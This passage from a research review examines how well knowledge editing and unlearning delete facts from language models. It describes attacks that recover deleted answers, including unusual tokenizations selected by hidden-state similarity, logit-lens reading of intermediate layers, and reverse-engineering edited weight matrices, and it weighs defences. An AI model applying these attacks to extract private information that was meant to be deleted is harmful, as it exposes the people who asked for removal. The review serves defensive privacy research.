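The old answer returns only if the model can recall the fact when the sentence is split into unusual tokens and the edit doesn't take effect on that version. A low bypass rate can therefore mean that the edit works across different tokenizations, or just that the model processes the unusual ones poorly.

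Baser and colleagues compare the edited model with the unedited one for MEMIT on Real Authors with Llama 3. Before the edit, 70.1 per cent of the alternative tokenizations produced the correct answer. After it, 43.8 per cent still did, 29.7 per cent produced the new answer and 26.5 per cent produced something else. About 30 per cent of the alternatives were thus useless to an adversary even before the edit. Assuming that the edit did not cause any of these to start giving the correct answer, 62 per cent (43.8 / 70.1) of the alternatives that worked before the edit still worked afterwards. By this measure, the edit looks considerably weaker than the bypass rate suggests.

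OLMo 2 has the lowest mean bypass rate, 32.7 per cent, against 40.1 per cent for the other four models together. Edits may reach further in OLMo 2, but part of its apparent resistance is probably poor reading of odd tokenizations. A smaller OLMo 2 model was the worst of the three that Zheng and colleagues tested on such tokenizations, and on most datasets about half of the edited OLMo 2's replies contained neither the old answer nor the new one.

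The 38.6 per cent figure also depends on how Baser and colleagues sampled the alternative tokenizations, so it is not a fixed property of the edited models. A sentence has far too many tokenizations to test them all, and most of them split it into small fragments, which models process less well. A sampling procedure that favoured longer pieces would give a different figure.

### Which models, methods and facts the test covers

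Four of the five models belong to the Llama family, including Tulu 3 and Tulu 3.1, which are Llama models with different later training, so the results come from only two families. All five are also small compared with gpt-oss-120b or Llama 3 405B. In the multilingual experiments, Ghosh and Jyothi found that larger models lost somewhat less performance on unusual tokenizations. On a question-answering task, the loss fell from 14.6 per cent for a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters to 10.8 per cent for one with 14 billion. If that trend continues, a larger edited model would give old answers more readily when prompted with unusual tokens. But the edit might also carry over to more tokenizations in a larger model, and these five models don't show which effect would be stronger.

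The prompts are in English, the language in which models best tolerate odd tokenizations, and the test includes no base models. An edited base model might reproduce the old fact but garble the name's spelling so badly that a search for the exact name would miss it.

Despite its title, the preprint covers little of what the field calls unlearning. Baser and colleagues excluded methods that work by further training, including gradient difference, preference training and RMU. They say these methods mostly suppress an answer instead of removing the knowledge, and disturb unrelated knowledge and abilities. The first objection is odd, since their own results suggest that locate-then-edit methods mostly suppress answers too. In a side experiment, ordinary further training left fewer gaps than MEMIT but did more damage to neighbouring facts, so the 38.6 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for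 further-training methods.

LTU is the only technique they kept that has unlearning as its main operation, but its inventors developed it to stop a model's tasks from interfering with each other as the model learns new ones. Its poor performance at hiding the author of a book is therefore not very surprising. The results for AlphaEdit and MEMIT are more informative, because other researchers do propose those techniques as ways to delete facts.

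The tested facts differ from the secrets that deletion is supposed to protect. Baser and colleagues illustrate the problem with the phone number of a man called John Doe, but their datasets contain public facts, many of which must occur in the training data very often and in many wordings. A model may have learned a phone number that appeared on one web page much more weakly, so it might fail to recall the number from an odd tokenization even without any edit. The bypass rate would then be lower and the number safer in practice, but not because of the edit.

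### Finding the edited facts and recovering the old answers

Random tokenizations show how far an edit reaches, but an adversary wants to know whether the developer changed a particular fact and what the model would have answered before the edit. Baser and colleagues built an attack, Toketive, that tries to determine both using only the released model.

The attack first runs the canonical prompt and records the model's reply and its hidden state at the end of the subject's name, in an intermediate layer. It then tries alternative tokenizations and selects some of them by how closely their hidden states resemble the canonical one. To detect an edit, it counts how many of the selected alternatives reproduce the canonical reply. In an unedited model a fair number do, so if hardly any do, the attack marks the fact as changed. To recover the old answer, it makes a second selection, discards all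 replies that contain the current answer, and ranks the remaining answers by frequency. This works because the old answer recurs, while wrong answers tend to be spread across many names.

Baser and colleagues found some support for using hidden states as a guide. In the unedited models, they tested how well the similarity of hidden states predicts whether an alternative tokenization will yield the right answer. Between a tokenization that works and one that fails, the working one has the more similar hidden state in 68 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A simple count of how much the token sequences differ picks out the working one in only 53 to 67 per cent of cases, where chance would be 50 per cent.

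For detection, the attack reaches a mean F1 score of 84.2 per cent. F1 combines precision P, the share of marked facts that the developer had really changed, with recall R, the share of changed facts that the attack marks:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Baser and colleagues tested every fact twice, once in the edited model and once in the original, so half of the cases involved an edit. A detector that marked every case as edited would have a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 66.7 per cent. The strongest competing method they tested, which selects tokenizations by the difference between token sequences, also averages 66.7 per cent. Their own method's 84.2 per cent is 17.5 points higher than both, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the score alone suggests.

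The attack wrongly flags about 12 per cent of unchanged facts as edited on average, which would be a problem for anyone searching a model without knowing where to look. If someone checked 1,000 facts, ten of which had been edited, an attack with 80 per cent recall would find eight of the edits and raise nearly 120 false alarms. The results also vary a good deal, and on World Facts with Tulu 3.1 the attack found only 45 per cent of the edits. According to the text, the detector's threshold was set on one combination and kept fixed for the other 179, but the caption of the chart that justifies the choice describes an average over all models, datasets and techniques. If the caption is right, the reported score is slightly too high.

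The recovery results are more worrying for a developer. The attack's first guess was the old answer for 60.9 per cent of facts, and its top five guesses included the old answer for 74.5 per cent. With random tokenizations instead of ones selected by hidden state, the figures were 30.7 and 36.9 per cent. Selection roughly doubled the recovery rate, so a defence that looks adequate against random tokenizations may fail against selected ones.

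Recovery should be even easier when the attacker already knows which fact was changed, because the detection step is then unnecessary. A stranger might know, for example, that a company removed a certain woman's number. The attack tries to recover an answer only after it has marked the fact as changed, so an edit that it misses apparently also counts as a failed recovery. On World Facts with Tulu 3.1, the top-five recovery rate is 45.0 per cent, exactly the share of edits that the attack detected.

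### An unexplained pattern in the hidden states

The attack works, but Baser and colleagues' explanation for it doesn't quite fit the data. They expect a tokenization very close to the canonical one to elicit the fact but also trigger the edit, and a very distant one to do neither, so the best candidates should lie in between. After the MEMIT edits to Real Authors in Llama 3, however, old answers clustered among the tokenizations whose hidden states were more similar to those of the canonical version, and new answers among the less similar ones. If closeness to the canonical version triggered the edit, the new answers should have clustered among the more similar tokenizations.

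The similarity may mainly reflect how well the model has recognized the subject. The toy layer gave the old answer the same lead for every form of the question. If an unusual tokenization of the subject's name weakens the model's recall, the old answer starts with a smaller lead, and even a small part of the edit's effect may overturn it. When the model recognizes the name well, the old answer has its full lead and can survive more of the effect. This would fit the finding that similar hidden states go with correct answers in unedited models. It is only a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring both the old answer's lead before the edit and the share of the edit that each tokenization receives.

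Baser and colleagues say they use the similarity as a practical guide and do not claim to explain where a model stores its facts. That is reasonable for an attack, which only has to succeed. A developer who wants to fix the weakness needs the explanation more, because it would indicate which tokenizations a better edit must cover.

### From an average to a single secret

It is tempting to read a bypass rate of 38.6 per cent as protection in the other 61.4 per cent of cases. But the adversary can try as often as he likes on his own machine. If every try had a 38.6 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five tries would be

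1 − (1 − 0.386)⁵ = 1 − 0.614⁵ ≈ 0.91.

With 30 tries, the chance that all of them fail would be less than one in two million.

Real tries are not independent in this way, because some facts leak easily and others hardly at all. In an extreme case, if 38.6 per cent of facts leaked under every tokenization and the rest under none, the mean would be the same, but five tries would still reveal only 38.6 per cent of facts. In a less extreme case, half of the facts might leak at a rate of 70 per cent and the other half at 7.2 per cent, again with a mean of 38.6. Five random tries would then reveal the old answer for 99.8 per cent of the first half and 31 per cent of the second, or about 65 per cent overall.

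In general, for a fact with bypass rate p, the chance of at least one bypass in n random tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. As p increases, this chance rises steeply at first and then levels off, so differences between facts always make the average success rate lower than the mean bypass rate would suggest. For five random tries, the true figure must therefore lie between 38.6 and 91 per cent. Narrowing that range would require the distribution of bypass rates across individual facts, but the preprint reports only averages.

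Even that distribution would be of limited use to the woman with the phone number, because she needs to know about one fact. The company could test her number directly before it publishes the model. Suppose it tries 30 random tokenizations and none of them produces the number. A number that leaks under one tokenization in twenty would still pass this test about a fifth of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A stranger who then tried 100 random tokenizations would have more than a 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. He could also select his tokenizations, as Toketive does, which this calculation doesn't account for.

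However, an adversary who sees the old answer may not recognise it as the right one. Someone who had never heard of *1984* and got the names Martin, Orwell and Moorcock from the same model could not tell from a single reply which of them was right. The success rates for repeated tries count a case as a success if the old answer appears in any of the replies. The recovery figures of 60.9 and 74.5 per cent better reflect what an adversary gains, because the attack has to rank its candidates without knowing the answer.

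How much this uncertainty protects the information depends on whether an attacker can check the candidates by other means. Someone with five possible phone numbers can dial each one. Five possible diagnoses for a patient are harder to verify, although even an unconfirmed list may do harm if it spreads. A developer could also try to find the tokenizations that leak and edit those.

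## Attempts to make edits hold across tokenizations and question formats

In mostly small experiments, researchers have tried two ways to repair edits that leak the old answer. One is to apply the edit to more inputs, including the unusual tokenizations that bring the old answer back. The other is to change a different part of the model, where a single change might affect every way of asking the question.

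### Editing the tokenizations that leak

In an appendix to *The Tokens Remember*, Baser and colleagues test the first repair, which they call adaptive MEMIT. The developer applies an ordinary MEMIT edit to the prompt in its canonical tokenization, then searches for an alternative tokenization that still gives the old answer. If the search finds one, the developer runs MEMIT on that token sequence with the same new answer and searches again. The procedure stops when a search finds nothing or after a set number of iterations. As written, it counts the ordinary edit as the first iteration, so four iterations seem to mean one ordinary edit and up to three further edits.

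Baser and colleagues tested edits to Llama 3 on 1,000 pairs of facts, editing one fact in each pair and using the other as a control that should not change. They picked pairs that the model represents in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the hidden states. They measured the ripple effect as the shift in the log-probability of the original answer, divided by the shift that ordinary MEMIT causes, so MEMIT scores 1.0 by definition. For comparison, they also tried plain fine-tuning, which trains all the weights on the new answer without trying to locate the fact.

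| Method | Bypass rate | Ripple effect relative to MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive MEMIT, two iterations | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| Adaptive MEMIT, three iterations | 0.09 | 6.7 |
| Adaptive MEMIT, four iterations | 0.04 | 8.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.08 | 5.2 |

The repair affects more tokenizations than the ones the developer edits. If the test used 30 tokenizations per fact, as in the main experiments, fixing three of them would lower the bypass rate by at most 0.10, but it fell by 0.28. Unusual tokenizations of the same sentence may therefore produce similar keys, so that repairing one also repairs others. Repeated editing may also have damaged the model's recall of the fact, which would lower the bypass rate. The share of replies that gave the new answer would help distinguish these explanations, but the appendix gives only the bypass rate.

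Even at a bypass rate of 0.04, an adversary who can try many tokenizations has a good chance of recovering the old answer. If every fact leaked at that rate, 30 random tries would recover it about 71 per cent of the time (1 − 0.96³⁰). Selecting tokenizations by their hidden states could reduce the number of tries needed. Baser and colleagues don't report how often their full attack recovers answers from the repaired model, which would matter more for a security claim than the bypass rate.

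The appendix gives no absolute figures, so it is also hard to tell how serious a ripple effect of 8.6 is. If ordinary MEMIT lowers the log-probability of a control answer by 0.05, the answer keeps 95 per cent of its probability. A shift 8.6 times as large still leaves it with 65 per cent, which would hardly matter. If the ordinary shift is 0.5, the answer keeps 61 per cent, but the larger shift leaves it with about 1 per cent, and the model would effectively lose the control fact.

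A developer might accept even the second case for a single phone number. But a company deleting 1,000 numbers would need up to 4,000 edits, and in earlier work on GPT-J, MEMIT steadily damaged neighbouring facts when applied to 2,000 facts one after another.

### How fine-tuning compares

Plain fine-tuning has a smaller ripple effect than three iterations of adaptive MEMIT (5.2 against 6.7) and about the same bypass rate (0.08 against 0.09). Adaptive MEMIT needs a fourth iteration to get a lower bypass rate than fine-tuning, and its ripple effect is then two-thirds larger than fine-tuning's. The fine-tuning used default settings, with no adjustment for the task.

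Fine-tuning does more damage to other knowledge than a single MEMIT edit, but that edit fails under about a third of the alternative tokenizations in this test. Once MEMIT has been repaired to a similar level of robustness, fine-tuning does less damage. This weakens one of the reasons Baser and colleagues give for leaving fine-tuning out of their main tests, which is that it damages other knowledge too much. A developer who wants a security boundary should compare methods at equal robustness. Baser and colleagues also left out a newer fine-tuning method, made for editing and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, so their main experiments may have missed some of the strongest candidates.

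There is some evidence against fine-tuning from other settings. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With ten training examples, the edited model chose the new answer to 25 per cent of questions on the changed subject and the fine-tuned model to 16.7 per cent. The questions had four options, so guessing would also score 25 per cent, and neither method had done much with ten examples. With 1,000 examples, the fine-tuned model's score sometimes fell to 12.5 per cent. This form of fine-tuning can therefore be unreliable, which is a reason to test it more carefully in the tokenization setting.

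### Is the trade-off fundamental?

In Baser and colleagues' experiment, making MEMIT more robust by repeating it increased the damage to closely related facts in one model. They describe this as "a fundamental robustness-locality trade-off", a broader claim that would require a reason to think no method can avoid the trade-off. Fine-tuning already improves on part of the trade-off seen with adaptive MEMIT.

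The choice of pairs makes the result harder to generalize. A control fact with a similarity above 0.9 to the edited fact is about as vulnerable to damage as a fact can be, so the absolute damage to a typical fact is probably smaller. The ratio could be higher or lower for typical facts, because Baser and colleagues divide by the damage from ordinary MEMIT, which these pairs also increase. On less similar pairs, ordinary MEMIT might do almost no damage and adaptive MEMIT only a little, and the ratio could then be higher than 8.6.

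The one-layer toy model helps show which part of the conflict is avoidable. In that model, no single edit could change the answer to the unusual form of the Space Needle question without also affecting a neighbouring landmark. But a developer who knows the edited key and the keys for the unusual form and the neighbour can solve for an update that has its full effect on both forms of the question and none on the neighbour. Such an update exists as long as none of the three keys is a linear combination of the other two.

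Meeting these conditions requires a larger update, which can do more harm to facts left unprotected. The smallest suitable update is 1.27 times the size of the ordinary edit if the unusual question and the neighbour don't overlap at all, and 2.7 times if their overlap is 0.9. In the toy model, the trade-off therefore worsens as the facts to be protected more closely resemble the unusual tokenizations. A real layer can also meet only as many of these conditions exactly as a key has entries, and a sentence of ordinary length has far more tokenizations than that. This limit may not matter much if the tokenizations share a small number of directions.

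Luo and colleagues found broader evidence of a tension between changing one fact thoroughly and leaving others alone. They tested the editing method AlphaEdit and the unlearning method ReLearn on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts from four school subjects in hierarchies, changed facts at different levels and asked about related and unrelated ones. In open-ended answers, editing spread too far in 35 per cent of cases and unlearning in 15 per cent. Old knowledge survived in 20 per cent of cases after editing and 35 per cent after unlearning. The tension was weaker in larger models but did not disappear.

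These experiments varied the questions but not the tokenization. They also compared only two methods, which tend to fail in opposite directions, so the results suggest that the tension is common but don't show how much of it a better method could remove. Baser and colleagues treat this as an open problem. They suggest that a model whose internal representations do not depend on how the text is split might be a better solution, but that would mean rethinking how language models handle tokens.

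### Changing the place where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Like Meng and colleagues, they assume that feed-forward layers look up a fact and later components turn it into an answer. If a developer edits only the later components, the fact (an athlete's sport, for example) is still in the hidden state, and the model may use it through other components to answer a different kind of question. Editing the lookup layers should keep the fact out of the hidden state.

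This would also explain why causal tracing might lead an editor to the wrong components. Tracing measures how much each component affects the final answer, and the components that format the answer have a large, direct effect on it. In Gemma-7B, tracing favoured later feed-forward layers over those that Guo and colleagues identified as the lookup stage. In Gemma-2-9B, it also picked out some of the lookup layers.

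To find those layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose quickly across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the feed-forward parts of those layers. Facts in CounterFact have too many possible answers for this method, so for those they used path patching, which disturbs the signal along one route between two components and measures the effect on the answer. They first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the feed-forward layers that supply input to those components.

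The comparison itself is well designed. Guo and colleagues trained every version of the model towards the new answers, with the same penalties for forgetting other facts or general text, and varied only which weights the training could change. They trained equal numbers of weights in the lookup layers, in the sites chosen by causal tracing or by a faster approximation called attribution patching, and in a random selection. In other versions, they trained all feed-forward layers or the whole model.

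The goal of one experiment was to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports as answers. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Basketball, usual prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
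| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random selection | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching. After unlearning, the model never gave the right sport on the usual prompt, which looks like perfect forgetting, but it chose the right one in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers instead removed most of this gap and preserved general knowledge slightly better than training the whole model did.

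The other experiments replaced facts. Guo and colleagues assigned 16 or 64 athletes, from a dataset of 1,567, to a different sport. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other versions. For 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, the same approach gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and did the least damage to neighbouring facts. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off, since the edits held in more formats and caused fewer side effects. But the advantage on paraphrases and neighbouring facts was not significant in a stricter comparison, which switched off selected weights and controlled how many.

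They also tested whether a little further training would bring the old answers back, by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asking about the other half, so that correct answers could not come directly from the new training data. Up to 63 per cent of the old answers returned in models edited at sites chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent in models edited at the lookup layers, which is below the one in three expected from guessing among the sports. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7 per cent, too little to show a difference between them.

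### Did the location make the difference?

These results are strong evidence against editing at the sites that causal tracing and attribution patching identify. The evidence for editing the lookup layers is weaker, because training the whole model without localization achieves much of the same effect. In the basketball experiment, whole-model training cut the multiple-choice score to 19.6 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues also report that several versions without an informed choice of location were competitive with theirs in the relearning test on athletes.

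A score of 11.0 per cent isn't obviously better for secrecy than 19.6 per cent either. A model with no information about the athletes would score about 25 per cent by chance. A score below that means the model still carries information about the right answer, which an adversary could use by checking which option the model picks least often. The training penalized the right answer directly, so a below-chance score is not surprising.

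The doubts about localization go back to *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, in which Peter Hase and colleagues questioned causal tracing as a guide to where to edit. They point out that a successful edit at a site suggested by tracing doesn't confirm the suggestion, because an edit somewhere else might have worked as well or better. They also note that a stronger tracing signal need not mean a more successful edit.

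Guo and colleagues agree with much of this. In their experiments, training at the traced sites often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. But they disagree about how widely the conclusion applies, because they think tracing targets the wrong thing and a method for finding the source of a fact can still help. The two positions are compatible if "localization" covers methods that find different parts of the model, as it seems to in Gemma-7B.

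Researchers have lacked a model in which they know where a fact is. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary models can't provide this, because two methods that agree on which weights hold a fact may both be wrong. Some of Guo and colleagues' evidence has a similar weakness. They used probes to choose the lookup layers for the athletes, and later to show that editing those layers had changed what the hidden states contain. Their multiple-choice results do not have this problem.

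Boglioni and colleagues therefore controlled which weights would store the facts. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of general text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights that could hold the facts. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while general text could change all of them. The details to be forgotten included email addresses, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, which resemble the woman's phone number much more than a famous athlete's sport does.

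Boglioni and colleagues then ran current unlearning methods on the models and compared the weights that each method changed with the weights that held the facts. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the forgotten facts. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it erased the facts more successfully than the current methods and resisted those attacks better.

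This is the best evidence so far that choosing the right location can help, but the case is unusually favourable because the researchers had confined each fact to a known set of weights, which ordinary training does not do. The set-up also puts existing methods at a disadvantage. The chosen weights are scattered at random through the model, so a method that works on whole layers or matrices could hardly match them, even if it is good at finding facts in ordinary models. The developer of an ordinary model would still have to find the right weights, if the fact has a well-defined location at all.

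### Question formats and tokenizations are different tests

Guo and colleagues did not test alternative tokenizations, and the six techniques in *The Tokens Remember* do not include theirs. An edit that holds across question formats may not hold across tokenizations, because the two changes affect the model at different points. A multiple-choice question about an athlete can leave the tokens of the name unchanged, so the lookup starts from familiar input and the main difference is in how later components use the result. Splitting the name into unusual pieces changes the input to the lookup itself.

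The model then has to assemble the name from fragments before it can recall anything about the athlete. This might take more layers than usual, in which case part of the lookup could happen above the layers that the developer edited. The edited layers might also respond differently to a hidden state that did not occur during the edit. Editing early layers may not prevent these failures, since MEMIT edits fairly early feed-forward layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) and its edits still fail under many tokenizations. But MEMIT calculates a narrow change to one matrix per layer from a few prompts, while Guo and colleagues trained whole feed-forward blocks, and fine-tuning the entire model generalized better across tokenizations than MEMIT did.

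The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could edit models in the lookup layers, at the traced sites, or throughout, test them all on the same questions in random and selected alternative tokenizations, and measure the damage to neighbouring facts at equal bypass rates. Llama 3 would be convenient to start with because both research groups have already used an eight-billion-parameter version of it.

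## What the edited weights reveal

Anyone who downloads an edited model can not only prompt it but also trace how its answer develops from layer to layer and examine the edited matrices, which the editing formulas change in a recognisable way. Either method could defeat an edit that holds under every tokenization.

### Twenty guesses at a deleted answer

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, ran the first systematic test of deletion by editing against an adversary who has the weights. They assume that he knows the question and wants the answer. He runs some procedure on the model that produces B candidate answers, and he succeeds if the right one is among them. For N deleted facts,

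success at B = (number of facts whose deleted answer is among the B candidates) / N.

Earlier work on extraction mostly required the first answer to be right (B = 1). Patil and colleagues consider this too strict a test of an attack, because a short list of guesses is often good enough. An attacker can try several passwords on an account, or harass someone by writing to every email address on the list without knowing which is right. And a woman who had asked a company to delete her work address would hardly be satisfied if the model still reliably included it in a list of ten.

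The maximum B depends on the secret. A website that locks an account after five wrong passwords limits the attacker to five candidates, but phone numbers have no such limit. The value of a list also depends on how many answers were plausible to begin with. Twenty blind guesses at a seven-digit number have about a two-in-a-million chance of including it, so an attacker with a list of 20 that contains the number has almost found it. If the question is which continent an island belongs to, a list of 20 can include all seven continents even if the model contains no information about the island.

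### Reading the answer before the last layer

A language model's last step turns only the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies that step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a rough estimate of what the model would output if it stopped there. In edited models, Patil and colleagues often found the deleted answer among the most probable tokens in intermediate layers, although it had disappeared by the last layer.

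They used this observation to build two attacks. One collects the most probable tokens from several layers, and the other collects the tokens whose probability changes most between consecutive layers. They also tried an attack that needs no access to the weights, in which a second model rewords the question and the attacker samples answers to each version.

The main tests used 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, a set of questions and answers based on Wikipedia. GPT-J already answered correctly on all of these facts, and each answer was one token long. The researchers deleted one fact at a time, usually by editing the model to give a meaningless reply. When they used ROME to delete CounterFact facts and allowed 20 candidate answers, reading the layers recovered 38 per cent of the deleted answers and rewording the question recovered 29 per cent. A single candidate was enough in 18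 per cent of cases.

Patil and colleagues single out a failure rate of 89 per cent, for MEMIT on zsRE with the meaningless reply as the target and the 20 candidates taken from the most probable tokens in intermediate layers. Across both editors and both datasets, deletion with this target failed against the layer-reading attacks in 37 to 89 per cent of cases and against rewording in 13 to 49 per cent. MEMIT leaked more than ROME, perhaps because it spreads the edit over several layers, but its edits were also weaker in some of these tests.

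The next table compares aims for a ROME edit on CounterFact. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of answers recovered with 20 candidates, and the last gives the drop in accuracy on neighbouring facts, in percentage points.

| Aim of the edit | Most probable tokens | Sharpest changes | Rewording | Loss on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless reply | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
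| Make the old answer improbable | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| Give a false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Keep the old answer out of the top tokens in chosen layers | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 6.4 |
| Make predictions in chosen layers as uncertain as possible | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| Cover reworded questions too | 56.4 | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |

Ordinary editing gives the model a false or updated answer, but on CounterFact, attacks still recovered almost all of the old answers. Patil and colleagues include this kind of editing only for comparison, since no developer wants a model to answer sensitive questions wrongly. On zsRE, the two layer-reading attacks recovered only 21 and 45 per cent of the old answers after the same kind of edit, so the near-total recovery on CounterFact doesn't hold generally.

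Some of the 38 per cent may be lucky guesses, because many CounterFact questions, such as those about a person's mother tongue, have few plausible answers. A model that had never learned the fact might still include the right language among 20 candidates, and the main results contain no such model for comparison. Luck would contribute almost nothing to recovering a phone number, but the attack would also be harder. If the number took three tokens and the right token was among the top 20 each time, the stranger would have up to 8,000 combinations to check, rather than ten million.

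### Defences that work against one attack

The most successful defence changes the edit so that the model's predictions become as uncertain as possible across a range of layers, including the last. With ROME, it cut the success rate of both layer-reading attacks to below 3 per cent on both datasets, although the researchers had not designed it to stop the attack based on sharp changes. Rewording still recovered 28 per cent of the answers on CounterFact and 19 per cent on zsRE. With MEMIT, the layer-reading attacks succeeded in 34 to 40 per cent of cases despite the defence.

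The defence also worked unevenly in other models. In GPT2-XL, the attack based on sharp changes still recovered 41 per cent of the answers. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the success rate of the layer-reading attacks dropped to between 3 and 5 per cent, but rewording succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the edits lowered the score on neighbouring facts by 17 points. Extreme uncertainty may itself be a clue to the edit, because a model whose training data never included a woman's name would normally still make typical guesses about her. A similar problem arises with text that a model suppresses too strongly, as described in the MUSE benchmark.

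Editing the reworded questions as well protected only against the exact wordings that the developer had edited. A more aggressive edit made rewording less successful, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 27.8 points. In *The Tokens Remember*, repeatedly editing alternative tokenizations worked better on inputs that the developer had not edited, but it also damaged the model's knowledge of related facts.

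Patil and colleagues nevertheless judge editing the most promising way to delete sensitive information, ahead of changing the training or fine-tuning data. They argue that if an edit really removed the answer from the weights, no future prompt could bring it out, and publishing the weights would be safe. This is a good reason to keep working on deletion from the weights, but it isn't evidence that present methods achieve it. Patil and colleagues call the problem "tractable but difficult" and warn that defences may always lag behind new attacks.

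### Why a small edit leaves a trace

All these attacks start from a question the attacker already has. Someone who doesn't know what to ask can also get information from the edited matrix because of the form of the update.

ROME's update multiplies the column v − Wk by a row made from the subject's key k and C⁻¹. Someone who has the matrix from before and after the edit can subtract one from the other and multiply the difference by C:

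(W′ − W)C = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C⁻¹ and C cancel, so every row of the result is a multiple of kᵀ. The attacker can therefore recover the direction of the subject's key from the difference between the two versions, and then only has to identify the subject. They can estimate C from ordinary text, without the developer's copy.

MEMIT changes many facts at once, so each row of the difference between the edited and original weights is a mixture of the edited subjects' keys. This difference normally has as many independent directions as there are edited facts, so it also reveals how many facts the developer changed. Ordinary training of all the weights does not confine the difference to so few directions.

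Without the earlier matrix, the stranger can't do the subtraction. But he can use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to write the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. If the edit is large compared with what training put in the matrix, it will show up among the largest pieces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports that in GPT2-XL the largest piece points in almost the same direction as a ROME edit, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The average is 0.77 for GPT-J and only 0.20 for Llama 3, where the edit is spread over several of the largest pieces.

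### When the original model is already public

Anyone who can download the original model can ask it for the deleted answer. Comparing the two versions may also reveal which facts someone wanted to remove, which can't be learned from the original alone.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, developed an attack for this situation. They assume the attacker has both sets of weights, knows the editing method, and has lists of possible subjects and questions that include the right ones. The attack first compares the key for each subject's name with the directions in the weight difference. It doesn't need the developer's exact wording, because a name produces nearly the same key in different sentences. It then looks for the question on which the edited model's output probabilities are much more concentrated than the original's, since an edited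 model usually gives its new answer a probability close to 1. Finally, the attacker asks the original model that question.

The tests covered GPT-J, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). After 10, 50 or 100 simultaneous edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the attack identified 93 to 100 per cent of the edited subjects on average. A simpler attack that compared only the two models' output probabilities found 43 to 96 per cent of the subjects after 100 edits, so the weights revealed more than the change in the models' answers did.

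Recovering the old answer was harder because the attacker also had to identify the question. After 100 MEMIT edits, the attack found the original answer within 20 candidates for 74 to 81 per cent of CounterFact facts and 42 to 65 per cent of zsRE facts, depending on the model. With one candidate, it found the answer for 32 to 35 per cent of CounterFact facts and 7 to 28 per cent of zsRE facts.

These are high rates for an attacker who starts without knowing which facts changed, but the lists make the task easier. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later attacks might not need the lists. An attacker could still make considerable progress with a telephone directory or a company's customer list. The attacker would then learn who had asked for a deletion, which may itself be sensitive and could not have been learned from the original model.

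This can happen even if a developer never publishes two versions of its own model, because many open-weight models start from a model that another company has already published. If the developer also trains the model further before releasing it, the weight difference includes both the edits and the further training, so the edits should be harder to isolate.

Sun and colleagues propose a defence that hides the edited subjects among decoys. It changes the rows of the update so that they point partly towards the keys of unrelated subjects, while keeping the edit's effect on the real ones. They measured how well this worked by the average rank of the real subjects in the attacker's list. With 100 edited subjects, a perfect attack would rank them in the first 100 places, an average of 50.5. For MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the average was 50.8 without the defence and 394 with it, at a strength where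 96 per cent of the edits still succeeded. At a higher strength, AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46 per cent.

An average rank of 394 makes the search longer, but an attacker who can check several hundred names would still find many of the edited subjects. The defence also makes the model more likely to make things up about the decoys. If the decoys are real people, it protects some people's privacy by making the model less accurate about others.

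### When only the edited model is public

If the original weights never left the company's servers, an attacker must recover the information from the edited weights alone. The attacker can still try the attacks by Patil and colleagues or alternative tokenizations, but not the method of Sun and colleagues, which requires the original weights.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tests whether the edited weights alone are enough to identify the inserted answer and undo the edit. The method is meant to defend against someone who edits a popular model to insert a falsehood and publishes the altered copy. Users of that copy would not have the clean weights or know what had changed.

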